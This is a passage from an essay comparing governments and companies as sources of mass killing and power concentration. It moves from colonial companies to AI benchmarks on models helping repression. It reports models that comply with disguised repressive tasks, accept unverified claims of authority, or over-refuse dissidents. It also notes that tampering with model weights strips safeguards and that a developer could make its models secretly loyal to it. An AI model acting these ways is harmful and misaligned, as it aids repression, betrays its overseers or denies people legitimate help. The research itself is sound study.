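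Yuwono and ter Braake write in their summary that 90% of the islanders died, but the archaeologist Peter Lape, whom they cite, gives 90% as the proportion killed, enslaved or deported. For Lontor, they also cite the historian Hans Straver, who thinks that 4,500 to 5,000 people lived there. Fewer than 100 of them died in battle, about 2,500 died of hunger and disease, and the Dutch enslaved 1,700. The company then brought in slaves to work the nutmeg plantations, and needed another 200 every year to keep their number at 4,000.

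The States General had given the VOC legal authority to act in its name, but the company's directors made the decision, their employee carried it out, and the ships and soldiers belonged to the company. The VOC was the main source here by almost any meaning of the term. Far fewer people died than in the twentieth-century cases, although few governments have destroyed a society so completely.

### The English company and the Bengal famine

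The English company did harm on a far larger scale, and it got its most important power from an Indian ruler. In 1765, after the company's troops had beaten the Mughal emperor's army, he granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Phillips and Sharman note that Indian land tax came to provide most of the company's income. The company spent much of this money on soldiers. By 1803, according to the historian William Dalrymple in *The Anarchy* (2019), it had an army of nearly 200,000 men, about twice the size of Britain's.

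The rains failed in Bengal in 1769, and famine followed. The Environment & Society Portal estimates that up to ten million people died, a third of the population, and attributes the deaths to a combination of drought, bad harvests and British policies. Borah's *The Total History of the Bengal Famine of 1769-70* also gives about ten million. However, nobody had taken a census of Bengal, and the one-third figure began as an estimate by company officials. Some historians think it is much too high.

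The company made the famine worse mainly through its taxes. It cut them very little during the famine and raised them by 10% for the following year. In 1772 its governor of Bengal, Warren Hastings, reported to the directors that it had collected more in 1771 than in 1768, although many taxpayers had died. He explained that revenue had been "violently kept up to its former standard". Officials in the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 similarly took a fixed quota of grain from a poor harvest. It is harder to say how many deaths the taxes caused in Bengal, because the drought would have killed many people under any ruler and the surviving figures are poor.

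If the usual estimate is roughly right, a company presided over one of the deadliest famines in history. A government would not necessarily have prevented it. More than two million people died in another Bengal famine in 1943 and 1944, after 85 years of rule by the British government. According to History Ireland's *Demographic crisis*, people in India and Bangladesh regard both as colonial famines, blaming the first on the company's greed and the second on the indifference of a government preoccupied with the Second World War.

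### Rubber companies in the Congo

In the Congo Free State, the companies and the state are hard to tell apart. King Leopold II of Belgium held the territory as a personal colony from 1885 to 1908. The Free State had few officials and was expensive to run, so in 1892 it gave two private companies, Abir and Anversoise, the exclusive right to collect rubber in two river basins. The state was to receive 2% of their profits, and Leopold was the majority shareholder in both.

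Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* describes how the companies worked. European agents, whose pay depended on how much rubber they obtained, counted the men in each village and demanded about four kilograms of dried rubber from each man every two weeks as a tax. In one area this took a man about ten days out of every fourteen. The companies enforced the quotas with armed sentries from other parts of the Congo, who they thought would be more willing to hurt the villagers. A single post had between 25 and 80 sentries with rifles, and another 65 to 100 men with cheaper guns in the villages around it. Sentries whipped, imprisoned or killed people who fell short, and took their relatives hostage. The sentries had to turn in a human hand for each bullet they used, to prove that they had not wasted it. If villagers fought back, the sentries could call in the state's army,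 the Force Publique.

Lowes and Montero also measure the damage that remains. Officials had drawn the boundaries around river basins when Europeans knew little about the interior, so villages just inside should have been much like villages just outside. The villages were similar on the characteristics Lowes and Montero could check, including rainfall, terrain, disease and exposure to the slave trade. In health surveys from 2007 and 2014, people just inside the old concessions have about 1.4 fewer years of education and are about 26% less wealthy than people just outside. The women and children are also shorter for their age. The companies had been there for only 14 years, about a century earlier. Most of the country's other big river basins show smaller differences at their edges, so geography is unlikely to explain these gaps.

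The companies had killed or replaced village chiefs who refused to enforce the quotas, and this seems to have had lasting effects. Lowes and Montero interviewed 520 people in Gemena, a town on the edge of the Anversoise concession, about the villages their families came from. Chiefs in villages inside the concession were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected than chiefs outside it, and they did less to maintain roads and schools. People from villages inside the concession trusted others more and were more willing to share money, perhaps because their families had learned to rely on one another when chiefs could not protect them.

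This is good evidence that the concessions did lasting harm, but it doesn't show how much of the harm to blame on the companies. People outside the boundary also lived under Leopold's state, but in areas open to any trader. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of everything that differed inside, namely a private monopoly, a quota and the state's permission to use force. It does not measure deaths. The common estimate of ten million deaths, about half the population, covers the whole of the Congo from 1880 to 1920 and includes deaths from disease.

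Replacing Leopold with an ordinary government did not stop the abuses at once, although Belgian officials announced a clean break after Belgium took over in 1908. *After Red Rubber* examines three incidents in one district between 1908 and 1914, and finds that violence by concession companies and brutal military repression continued.

### How governments took these powers back

The two East India companies got their legal right to fight and govern from states, but they created or captured most of their own state machinery. This supports Phillips and Sharman, who reject the idea that such companies were either acting simply as companies or just borrowing a state. A charter gave a company permission to fight and govern, and kept its own countrymen from competing with it. But the English crown had no administration in Bengal to lend, so the English company built its own army and took over the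 local tax system, partly with money from trade and later with Bengal's taxes. The Congo companies depended more on a state, since they needed Leopold's army behind them.

Phillips and Sharman give two reasons for the decline of company-states. The first is that ruling large populations and fighting wars on land came to cost more than they earned. The VOC was bankrupt by 1800, and the Dutch government took over its territories. The second is that European governments became much better at ruling from a distance, for example by sending out salaried officials chosen by examination, so they no longer needed companies to do it. When several governments tried to revive the model in Africa and the Pacific in the late nineteenth century, the new companies either collapsed within a few years or kept losing money.

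Britain brought the East India Company under state control slowly. Parliament began to supervise the company in 1773, after the famine caused a scandal and the company needed a government loan. It created a board to oversee the company in 1784, ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and stopped it trading altogether in 1833. The government took over the rule of India in 1858, after a huge uprising against the company. Canada's Hudson's Bay Company gave up its governing powers in 1870 in return for payment.

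The East India Company at one point commanded more soldiers than the British government, yet it never fought that government for control. Its army was in India, while its directors, its shareholders and the parliament that could rewrite its charter were in London. This is an encouraging sign that states can control powerful companies, but the British government took 85 years to go from first supervising the company to finally taking it over. A government would have much less time to control a company that was growing stronger every month.

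### IBM and the Nazi state

A company can also contribute to mass killing by supplying the state that does it. The American company IBM owned 90% of Dehomag, a German firm that leased out Hollerith machines. These machines sorted and counted records by reading holes in punched cards. The Nazi government used them for censuses that recorded who was Jewish, and to run railways and concentration camps.

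In *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), the journalist Edwin Black argued that IBM knowingly helped the Nazi regime. The company designed systems for the regime's needs and was the only source of the billions of cards the machines used. The book's website makes the strongest claim, that Hitler could reach "the staggering numbers of the Holocaust" only with IBM's help. In *What punch cards teach us about AI risk*, the software engineer Cantrill points out that Black is more cautious in his preface, where he accepts that the Holocaust would have happened without IBM. Black's claim is that IBM's help made it faster and larger.

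Black's main evidence is that a much higher share of Jews died in the Netherlands than in France. The Dutch had a well-developed punch-card system, whereas in France the official in charge of the machines sabotaged the work. The historian Friedländer (2001), in *Was IBM Good For the Jews?*, replies that if the machines explained the difference, the sabotage should have protected foreign Jews in France as well as French ones. But the police found foreign Jews much more often. Friedländer overstates this by calling their deportation almost total, since more than half survived, but the objection is still a good one.

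Friedländer also doubts that the machines mattered much in eastern Europe. In Warsaw the Germans held a census of Jews in October 1939 and had the results within two days, probably because they used Hollerith machines. But when the deportations began in July 1942, the Jewish police rounded up about 6,000 people a day without needing a sorted list. Across most of Poland and the occupied Soviet Union, the Germans ordered Jews to report to a particular place.

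Another historian, David Cesarani, accepts in his Times Higher Education review of the book that the machines counted Jews, but notes that people had to collect the information first. He also rejects Black's description of a "strategic alliance". IBM's head, Thomas Watson, deceived the Nazis to avoid German taxes and fought their attempts to take control of Dehomag. During the war IBM served both sides. Cesarani concludes that Black had shown capitalism to be amoral.

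IBM might have had bargaining power before the war. According to Cantrill, the cards were hard to make precisely enough, and each could go through a calculation only once, so customers needed a constant supply. That power shrank once Germans controlled the machines. In 1939 Dehomag asked for advanced machines that IBM owned in Austria, which Germany had annexed. Watson refused unless IBM got full ownership of Dehomag, then gave way without getting it. After the United States entered the war, a German custodian of enemy property oversaw the business, and the machines kept running. The killing was the Nazi government's decision throughout, and the government would have needed officials and police to carry it out whatever machines it used.

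### Tobacco and the slave trade

The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century, the same order of magnitude as Rummel's total for murders by governments. The companies relied on addiction, advertising and deceit rather than force. In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer grew, American manufacturers published a statement in more than 400 newspapers casting doubt on it and promising to cooperate with public health officials. In 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the manufacturers had deceived the public about the dangers for decades. The historian Robert Proctor estimates that one person dies for every million cigarettes smoked, and that a manufacturer earns about $10,000 from each million sold.

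These deaths are hard to compare with deaths in a famine or a genocide. Lifelong smokers lose about ten years of life on average, while a famine kills many small children. Smokers also chose to start, although many started as teenagers and then could not stop. The tobacco trade was not entirely private either, since several governments have run tobacco monopolies and China's state company makes over 40% of the world's cigarettes. Governments have also done a lot to reduce smoking by taxing cigarettes and banning advertisements.

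Tobacco therefore shows that companies, not only states, can cause deaths on the largest scale. It is much less relevant to power concentration, because selling cigarettes to a billion people did not give tobacco executives the power to command them.

Private merchants ran much of the Atlantic slave trade. Traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships, and nearly two million died during the crossing. England at first gave its trade to a chartered company, the Royal African Company, but in 1698 Parliament opened it to other merchants, who eventually carried far more people than the company did. These merchants did not need to govern territory, but slavery still depended on the state, because colonial courts treated people as property and militias put down revolts.

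### From companies to AI

Katja Grace, an AI-risk researcher, uses the record of corporations to question a standard argument that AI will destroy humanity. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace restates the argument with corporations in place of AI systems:

1. Corporations pursue goals, because doing so is useful.
2. It is hard to give a corporation goals that match human values, and a powerful organisation whose goals differ even slightly might produce a terrible future.
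3. Corporations can do far more than any individual, so they could take control of the future.

Applied to corporations, the argument for AI risk would imply that they will probably ruin the future. Most people don't believe this, so Grace infers that the argument "proves too much". Anyone defending it must name a relevant difference between corporations and AI systems. For instance, corporations consist of humans, who can restrain them from within, and perhaps corporations are not clever or coherent enough to take over. The defender would then have to show that AI systems lack these limits.

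Large corporations have existed for centuries, and the problems they cause have so far stayed manageable. Grace used this evidence in writing about AI systems that take power for themselves, but it could also reassure someone worried about AI companies.

The Effective Altruism Forum post that treats the most powerful organisations as the most dangerous replies to Grace and objects that corporations are the wrong ones to examine. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized enormous power over their own people, although none has ruled the whole world or lasted forever. In the comments, the writer imagines a second Earth where no organisation is bigger than a family, and argues that if its people asked us whether larger ones would be dangerous, it would be a mistake to tell them only about corporations. The writer concludes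 that people who reason from human organisations to AI should consider both corporations and governments, and that it is unclear whether the record of governments supports the argument for AI risk or undermines it.

Grace says that "humans and other organized human groups" have remained able to control corporate harms. Companies may look safer only because governments, the most important of those groups, stop them from keeping armies.

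To see how misleading this could be, suppose there are a hundred companies and a hundred governments, all with equally ruthless leaders, and that any organisation with an army has a one in ten chance of committing a massacre in a given century. If all the governments have armies and companies aren't allowed them, we should expect about ten massacres that century, all by governments. A historian could easily conclude that governments attract worse people, even though the two groups differed only in whether they had armies.

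Companies that had soldiers are a better test of motives, and their record in the Banda Islands, Bengal and the Congo is bad. But these companies are also an unusual sample, because they operated far from home, among people whom Europeans thought they could treat as they liked. Governments behaved terribly in the same circumstances. After a German colonial company failed in South West Africa, now Namibia, the German government took charge, and between 1904 and 1908 its army killed most of the Herero people.

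Still, the record is some evidence about motives. No company with an army tried to exterminate a people across a whole continent for the sake of an ideology, as the Nazi government did, and it is hard to see how that could have been profitable. The Dutch West India Company lost its part of Brazil to the Portuguese largely because powerful directors and shareholders had decided that peace was more profitable than war. But the profit motive did not protect the people of the Banda Islands, where the VOC risked losing money to secure a monopoly that later became very profitable.

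The Hudson's Bay Company also existed for profit, and its charter allowed it to make war on indigenous peoples. Yet it governed a vast territory for two centuries without anything like the conquest of Banda. Phillips and Sharman note that it depended almost entirely on indigenous suppliers for its furs. These suppliers knew the country and could stop bringing furs in, whereas the VOC could replace the Bandanese with slaves. The Congo companies also depended on local people, since nobody else would collect the rubber, but this gave the villagers almost no protection because they could not safely refuse.

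## Whether AI ends rulers' need for human cooperation

Rulers depend on soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers much as the Hudson's Bay Company depended on its fur suppliers. The worry that AI could end this dependence rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Anyone who wants to seize or keep power unlawfully has needed many people to cooperate.
2. Those people could refuse, and the risk that they would has limited what rulers attempt.
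3. AI systems will be able to do most of these people's work.
4. So a ruler with enough AI systems will escape an old check on power.

The fourth step doesn't quite follow from the third, because the AI systems also have to obey. A dictator who wants to fire on a crowd gains nothing by replacing soldiers who refuse with drones that also refuse. The argument therefore depends on how much human refusals have restrained rulers, and on whether AI systems would refuse less often.

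### Soldiers, officials and taxpayers

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways a government's army, police and intelligence services tie it to the population. First, the government cannot do too much harm to these forces, or to the people they recruit from, because the forces could overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else did. Second, their members can refuse particular orders, alone or as whole units. Officials can resist in milder ways, such as losing a file or interpreting a rule generously. Automation would weaken all of these ties. A government using drones against a crowd would not have to rely on soldiers who might have relatives in it, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it starts.

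Workers and taxpayers restrain governments more slowly. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that relying on their people for money and military service made states more responsive to them. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs motivated soldiers has a reason to extend political rights. If AI systems produced most of a country's output, most tax revenue would come from the firms that owned them, and the government would have less reason to invest in everyone else.

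The closest existing comparison is rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other resources. Kulveit and colleagues think these governments can ignore their citizens more easily because they need less tax revenue from them. The evidence on oil is disputed. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found that growing reliance on resources did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

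Oil states still need people's cooperation. In late 1978 a strike by Iranian oil workers almost stopped the country's exports and helped bring down the shah. The Gulf monarchies share oil money with their citizens partly to avoid unrest. A government that lived on taxes from automated firms and relied on automated police would have much less to fear from strikes or unrest, so it would share its wealth only if it wanted to.

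AI will probably not replace all the people rulers depend on at the same time. A language model could write thousands of case files as cursory as the NKVD's in an hour. But people still have to make arrests in person, and drones are better at watching or killing people than at searching a flat. People also have to repair power stations and data centres until robots can. So officials may lose their leverage well before police officers and electricians do.

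### Leipzig, Moscow and Beijing

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government. The authorities had assembled roughly 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen, though some militiamen had not turned up, and hospitals had prepared for casualties. Three local party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm, without permission from Berlin. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting district party chief, phoned the leadership for instructions, and Egon Krenz promised to call back. While Hackenberg waited, the crowd became too big to stop without a massacre, and he let it pass, a month before the Berlin Wall opened.

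It is hard to say that anyone refused to obey that night, because historians have found no clear order to shoot. Hackenberg and Krenz each seem to have wanted somebody else to take responsibility. The Soviet troops in East Germany, who had crushed an uprising there in 1953, also stayed in their barracks, because Moscow decided to keep them there.

In August 1991 a group of Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. The plotters included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so they formally commanded nearly every armed unit in the country. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building with a large crowd outside, and one tank commander moved his vehicles to defend the building. The plotters wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm it, but the unit's officers expected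 a bloodbath and refused. The heads of the air force and the paratroopers stalled or sided with Yeltsin. The coup collapsed on its third day, after three civilians had died.

Refusals within the army did not stop the crackdown in Beijing in 1989. That May, Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead it into the city to enforce martial law. The authorities replaced him with other officers and jailed him for five years. On the night of 3 June, soldiers from the 38th and other armies shot their way to Tiananmen Square. Estimates of the dead range from a few hundred to several thousand. Some units stalled or abandoned their vehicles, but the government had brought in enough troops from around the country to proceed without them.

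Rulers can evidently survive a refusal if they are determined and can replace whoever refuses. The Chinese leadership was determined in 1989, whereas the Soviet coup plotters of 1991 hesitated to take responsibility for deaths. Cooperation is also often easy to get, as it was for the wartime deportations from Leipzig and the Rwandan genocide. If AI ended the need for cooperation, it would remove a check that has stopped some rulers but has not been reliable.

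### Why counting people is misleading

A simple model shows why the number of people a plot needs might matter. Suppose that a plot needs n people, that each refuses with probability q regardless of what the others do, and that one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that everyone complies is (1 − q)ⁿ. With 200 people, each with a 1% chance of refusing, this is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only 10 people, each still with a 1% chance of refusing, it rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

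The model's two main assumptions, that one refusal is enough to stop the plot and that people decide independently, are both wrong. Xu's case shows that a single refusal may achieve nothing. If stopping the plot took 20 refusals among 200 people, and each person independently had a 1% chance of refusing, the plot would almost never be stopped, since on average only two would refuse. Yet large numbers of people do sometimes refuse together, which suggests that their decisions are linked.

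Cutting the number of people a plot needs can make almost no difference if their decisions are linked. Suppose that everyone responds to the same events, so that in 98 cases out of 100 nobody refuses, and in the other two each person has a 50% chance of refusing. The average refusal rate is still 1%, but the plot now has everyone's cooperation about 98% of the time whether it needs 200 people or 10.

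Officers' decisions are linked mainly because each wants to end up on the winning side. Suppose an officer dislikes a coup enough to count joining it as a loss of 2, but would lose 10 by being on the losing side, whichever side that is. If the coup succeeds with probability p, the officer's expected loss is 2 + 10(1 − p) from joining and 10p from opposing, so joining is better when p is above 0.6. An army of such officers could carry out a coup that none of them wanted, or abandon it within hours if they came to expect failure.

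The political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed participants in Ghanaian coups and argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that coups are coordination problems of this kind. Plotters seize the radio station to announce that they have already won, which makes other soldiers expect everyone else to fall in line. The Moscow plotters did this badly. Soviet television showed their nominal leader's hands trembling at a press conference and Yeltsin speaking from the top of a tank.

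AI could affect this coordination long before it replaced every soldier. Suppose a coup fails if 30% of the army's fighting strength refuses to join. If obedient machines supply half of the army's strength, 60% of the human soldiers would have to refuse. Once machines supply more than 70%, the soldiers cannot stop the coup even if they all refuse. Officers who know this will also think the coup more likely to succeed, so some who would have held out will join. The few people who maintain the machines would each have more leverage than an ordinary soldier has now, but a ruler can screen ten technicians for loyalty much more carefully than 100,000 conscripts.

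### Do AI systems obey?

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison between people and machines. In one experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions for someone else to report die rolls on their behalf, and higher reports earned more money. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 other people, who had a financial incentive to follow them, and to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When an instruction called for outright cheating, 42% of the people complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

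In a second experiment, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to report their earnings on a tax return, with 35% going to the Red Cross. People followed 26% of the fully dishonest instructions, and GPT-4 followed 61%. The wording of the instructions does not seem to explain the gap, because in the die-roll experiment it remained when people received instructions meant for machines and machines received instructions meant for people. Warnings made the models more honest, especially an explicit ban at the end of the user's message, but someone giving a dishonest order is unlikely to add one.

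Köbis and colleagues also studied the people giving orders. About 95% were honest when they did the reporting themselves, but only about 15% were honest when they could instead set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. A head of government could similarly tell an AI system to prevent unrest and avoid asking how it did so.

Lying about a die is very different from persecuting dissidents. *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to the real concern. It gave eight models 585 requests for help with things like censorship and war crimes, many of them based on the history of 34 countries. The table shows how often four of the models gave harmful answers in four categories, as judged by an automatic classifier.

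| Model | Censorship | Human rights violations | Propaganda | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% | 0% | 5% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 5% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 3% | 20% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 28% | 59% | 36% |

Anyone can download Mistral 7B and run it without its developer's permission. Pandey and colleagues tampered with the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of several downloadable models and then got harmful answers almost every time. A government that held the weights of a stronger model could try tampering with them too.

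*The Dictatorship Eval*, by the political scientist Andy Hall, tested five newer models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios presented at six levels of disguise. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them, Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%. But when Hall asked for a routine change to software plainly meant for repression, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning the database's purpose, and Claude Opus 4.6 added logging to a system that gave worse answers to a company's critics.

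This is the most worrying result because large organisations divide their work in this way. A German railway clerk who billed the police for transporting deportees did not have to agree to genocide. A model that refuses only when someone describes the whole plan would hinder it about as little as that clerk did.

Later models have not improved steadily. Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, reports that Anthropic has begun to train and test its models on his scenarios and that Claude Opus 4.8 did better on them. Some of that gain may come from training on them, and Hall wants new scenarios that developers cannot see. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, that model cooperated with misuse less than any other the company had tested. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that the new model cooperated with misuse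 somewhat more readily than Opus 5, and more readily accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify. The second weakness matters a lot here because someone giving an unlawful order will usually claim the authority to give it.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. On average, the models refused 23.6% of requests to gain power by taking it from someone else. They refused 13.8% when the loser was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society, so they gave at least some help with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. These results are less alarming than they look, because the requests did not specify any means and included fiction and ordinary ambitions such as displacing a boss, and the researchers had switched off the models' reasoning. The differences between models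 are more informative, because a ruler who could choose among suppliers would need only the model that refused least. Average refusal rates for all requests involving power ranged from 1% to 35%. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) similarly found that most of 17 models would help with authoritarian states' foreign influence campaigns at least some of the time.

The best commercial models refuse open requests to help with repression quite reliably, perhaps more reliably than people would. But these tests all measure how models respond to an outsider who types a request. Free Systems accepts that the chief executive of a leading developer, or a powerful official, could always get around a model's safeguards.

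### Training AI systems to refuse

Some developers hope AI models can provide the check that rulers' need for human cooperation has provided. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith argue that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed "many hands", and that AI could remove this check by making those people unnecessary. They therefore want Claude to think of itself as one or more of those hands. Just as a human soldier might "refuse to fire on peaceful protesters", Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

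To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the action is open or secret. Claude must never help with the most flagrant power grabs. It has to use judgement in other cases, partly because governments and companies often seek power legitimately.

If this worked, it could be a stronger check than human soldiers ever provided. Every copy of a model has the same training, so the copies would tend to refuse together, without waiting to see which side was winning. That would remove the coordination problem that keeps unwilling officers in line. But for the same reason, one successful alteration could make all the copies obey. Prison did not make Xu willing to lead his army into Beijing, but retraining can make a model willing. Askell and Carlsmith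 also want Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, which includes people's ability to correct its values. That is a sensible precaution against a model with bad values, but it lets whoever legitimately controls the training decide whether the check remains.

The constitution also applies only to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has some specialised models that do not fully fit it. Anthropic notes that "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack safeguards, exist during training. A public model's refusals are therefore weak evidence of what a version used by a defence ministry or inside the company would do.

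Hall describes the dispute over who should decide what a model refuses. One side argues that AI systems will do more and more of a government's work, and that without good values they would be tools for whoever holds power. The other argues that an elected government and the courts already decide what officials may do, and that a company that trains its models to refuse puts its own judgement above theirs. A model often cannot tell whether a request to "streamline content moderation workflows" is ordinary administration or part of a censorship system. When Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

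A US presidential memorandum of June 2026, quoted in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), calls for national-security AI to be "steerable, and controllable" and to follow the law as well as government policies and guidance. If a policy is unlawful, a system can't follow both the policy and the law. Cotra's proposal to train models to obey the law would have the system follow the law in that case. The proposal would not help against a ruler who controls the legislature, because the ruler could change the law first, as the Nazi government did to take deported Jews' property. Askell and Carlsmith anticipate this problem and do not want Claude's support for checks and balances to depend on what the law requires.

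Refusals can also help rulers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the names of the cities and the word for the government. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the activity was in China than when it was abroad or in an invented place. They were also less likely to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even in support of the government, as a regime would want if it feared any gathering it had not organised itself.

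Liu and colleagues cannot show that Chinese regulation caused this behaviour. They also found no statistically significant difference between Chinese and American developers in how far their models singled out political requests for refusal. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, however, Pan and Xu had found substantially higher refusal rates among models from China.

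The problem extends beyond models from authoritarian countries. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, reports that models refused 34% of requests for flyers and poems criticising the authorities in repressive countries, compared with 14% for freer ones. *Blind Refusal* (2026) covers models' refusals to help users evade rules that are unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The researchers' post about the paper in the Philosophy of Computing newsletter, also titled *Blind Refusal* (2026), adds that models were also too deferential when users wanted help evading authoritarian measures like those in Hall's scenarios. Models with both faults would help a government build its surveillance system but refuse to help a dissident avoid it.

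### Companies without a state

The argument from lost cooperation is usually made about heads of government, but it applies to anyone who has to command people. The uprising that ended the East India Company's rule began among its own troops. In April 1857, 85 Indian cavalrymen at Meerut refused to use cartridges that they believed would violate their religion. The company jailed them, their comrades mutinied, and the revolt spread across northern India. If the company had used obedient machines instead of those soldiers, it would not have faced a mutiny.

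AI developers depend on their staff in a similar way. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him, and it did. Employees could have used the same leverage against Altman, but they would lose most of it if AI systems did the research.

A developer also needs a state, because it relies on courts to enforce its contracts and on police and soldiers to protect its data centres. With enough capable AI systems, it might be able to provide more of this protection itself, or to keep control of the machines it sells to a government by making them secretly loyal to the developer. A head of government has an easier route, because they already have an army and only need to automate it. A developer would have to acquire weapons while the state could still send people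 to switch off its computers.

Not needing human cooperation therefore helps both governments and companies, but in different ways. A government would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse to fire on their fellow citizens. A company has no soldiers and would find it very hard to persuade 100,000 people to fight against their own country, but with AI it might not need to.

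## The case that governments are the main source

The case against governments starts from the army and the legal authority that a head of government already has. It has four premises:

1. Governments already hold armed force and the legal authority to compel people.
2. AI makes that force cheaper to use and extends its reach.
3. Some rulers want to entrench themselves.
4. The checks that now restrain rulers may fail to stop them.

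Most of this could also be true of a developer, whose chief executive might be ambitious, have excellent AI and face weak checks. Only the first premise clearly separates governments from companies. So the claim that governments are the main source, rather than just one source, depends on how much their existing force will still matter when AI is very capable.

### Armed force and legal authority

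The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops and China has about two million. AI developers employ security guards but have no armed forces. Governments can also tax, search, arrest and conscript people. Most people comply without being threatened, because they think they should or expect everyone else to.

This authority extends to the developers themselves, who seem to have no comparable power over heads of state. The US Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put government orders first, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. The regulators then stopped the stock-market launch of his payments company, and he disappeared from public view for about three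 months.

Governments lag far behind developers in technical skill, but they can buy AI systems they can't build. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, studied six government and police AI systems in six countries, and found that private firms had supplied or helped to build four of them. Governments could also seize the equipment that AI systems run on. Amodei worries that non-democratic countries with large data centres might take them over and use the AI systems running there, although he notes that this would not let them develop better ones.

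The skill gap matters more if AI improves very quickly. A government that took over a developer would need the researchers to keep working, at least until AI systems could do the research. If they resigned or worked slowly, the government might own a model that a rival soon surpassed.

### What AI adds to surveillance

In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people and had roughly twice as many informants, in a country of 16 million. It still could not listen to everyone. If a million people each talked for an hour a day, listening to all of it would take 125,000 people working eight-hour shifts. An AI system that could transcribe and assess an hour of speech for one cent would do the same job for $10,000 a day.

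AI could make some legal protections much weaker. Amodei thinks the US constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation held in public. Such recordings used to be of little use because nobody could sort through them, but AI could use them to estimate most citizens' loyalties.

The best-documented existing system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which police use in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes how it works. The organisation obtained a November 2017 version of the app that officials use and hired a German security company to reverse-engineer it. At the time, China was detaining Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in "political education" camps, which held up to a million people by credible estimates.

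Officials use the app to record personal details, down to a person's exact height and the colour of their car, and the IJOP links these to the person's identity number. It also tracks phones, identity cards and vehicles, and monitors electricity use. It flags behaviour classed as abnormal, such as using a phone registered to someone else, for officials to investigate. Other grounds for suspicion include using WhatsApp, donating to a mosque and often avoiding the front door. Officials then decide whom to detain. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) reports on a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, whom the IJOP had apparently flagged before officials evaluated them and sent them to the camps.

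The AI in this system was less impressive than the scale of the repression suggests. The cameras that fed it used advanced image recognition, but Sania and colleagues report that simple rules determined who would be detained. The authorities also needed many people to visit homes, question suspects and guard the camps. The IJOP is therefore stronger evidence of what a government will do with surveillance technology than of whether AI can replace the people who carry out repression.

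The app scores the officials who use it and shows their superiors how well they are performing, which could matter a great deal to a ruler. Dictators have more to fear from insiders than from crowds. Of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, coups removed 205 and popular uprisings removed 32, according to the political scientist Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). An AI system that could reliably detect disloyal generals might do more to keep a dictator in power than one that watched every citizen.

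### Unrest and facial recognition in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI helps the Chinese government suppress unrest. It combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts, and identified 28,023 contracts between security agencies, mostly police, and companies that make facial-recognition AI. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

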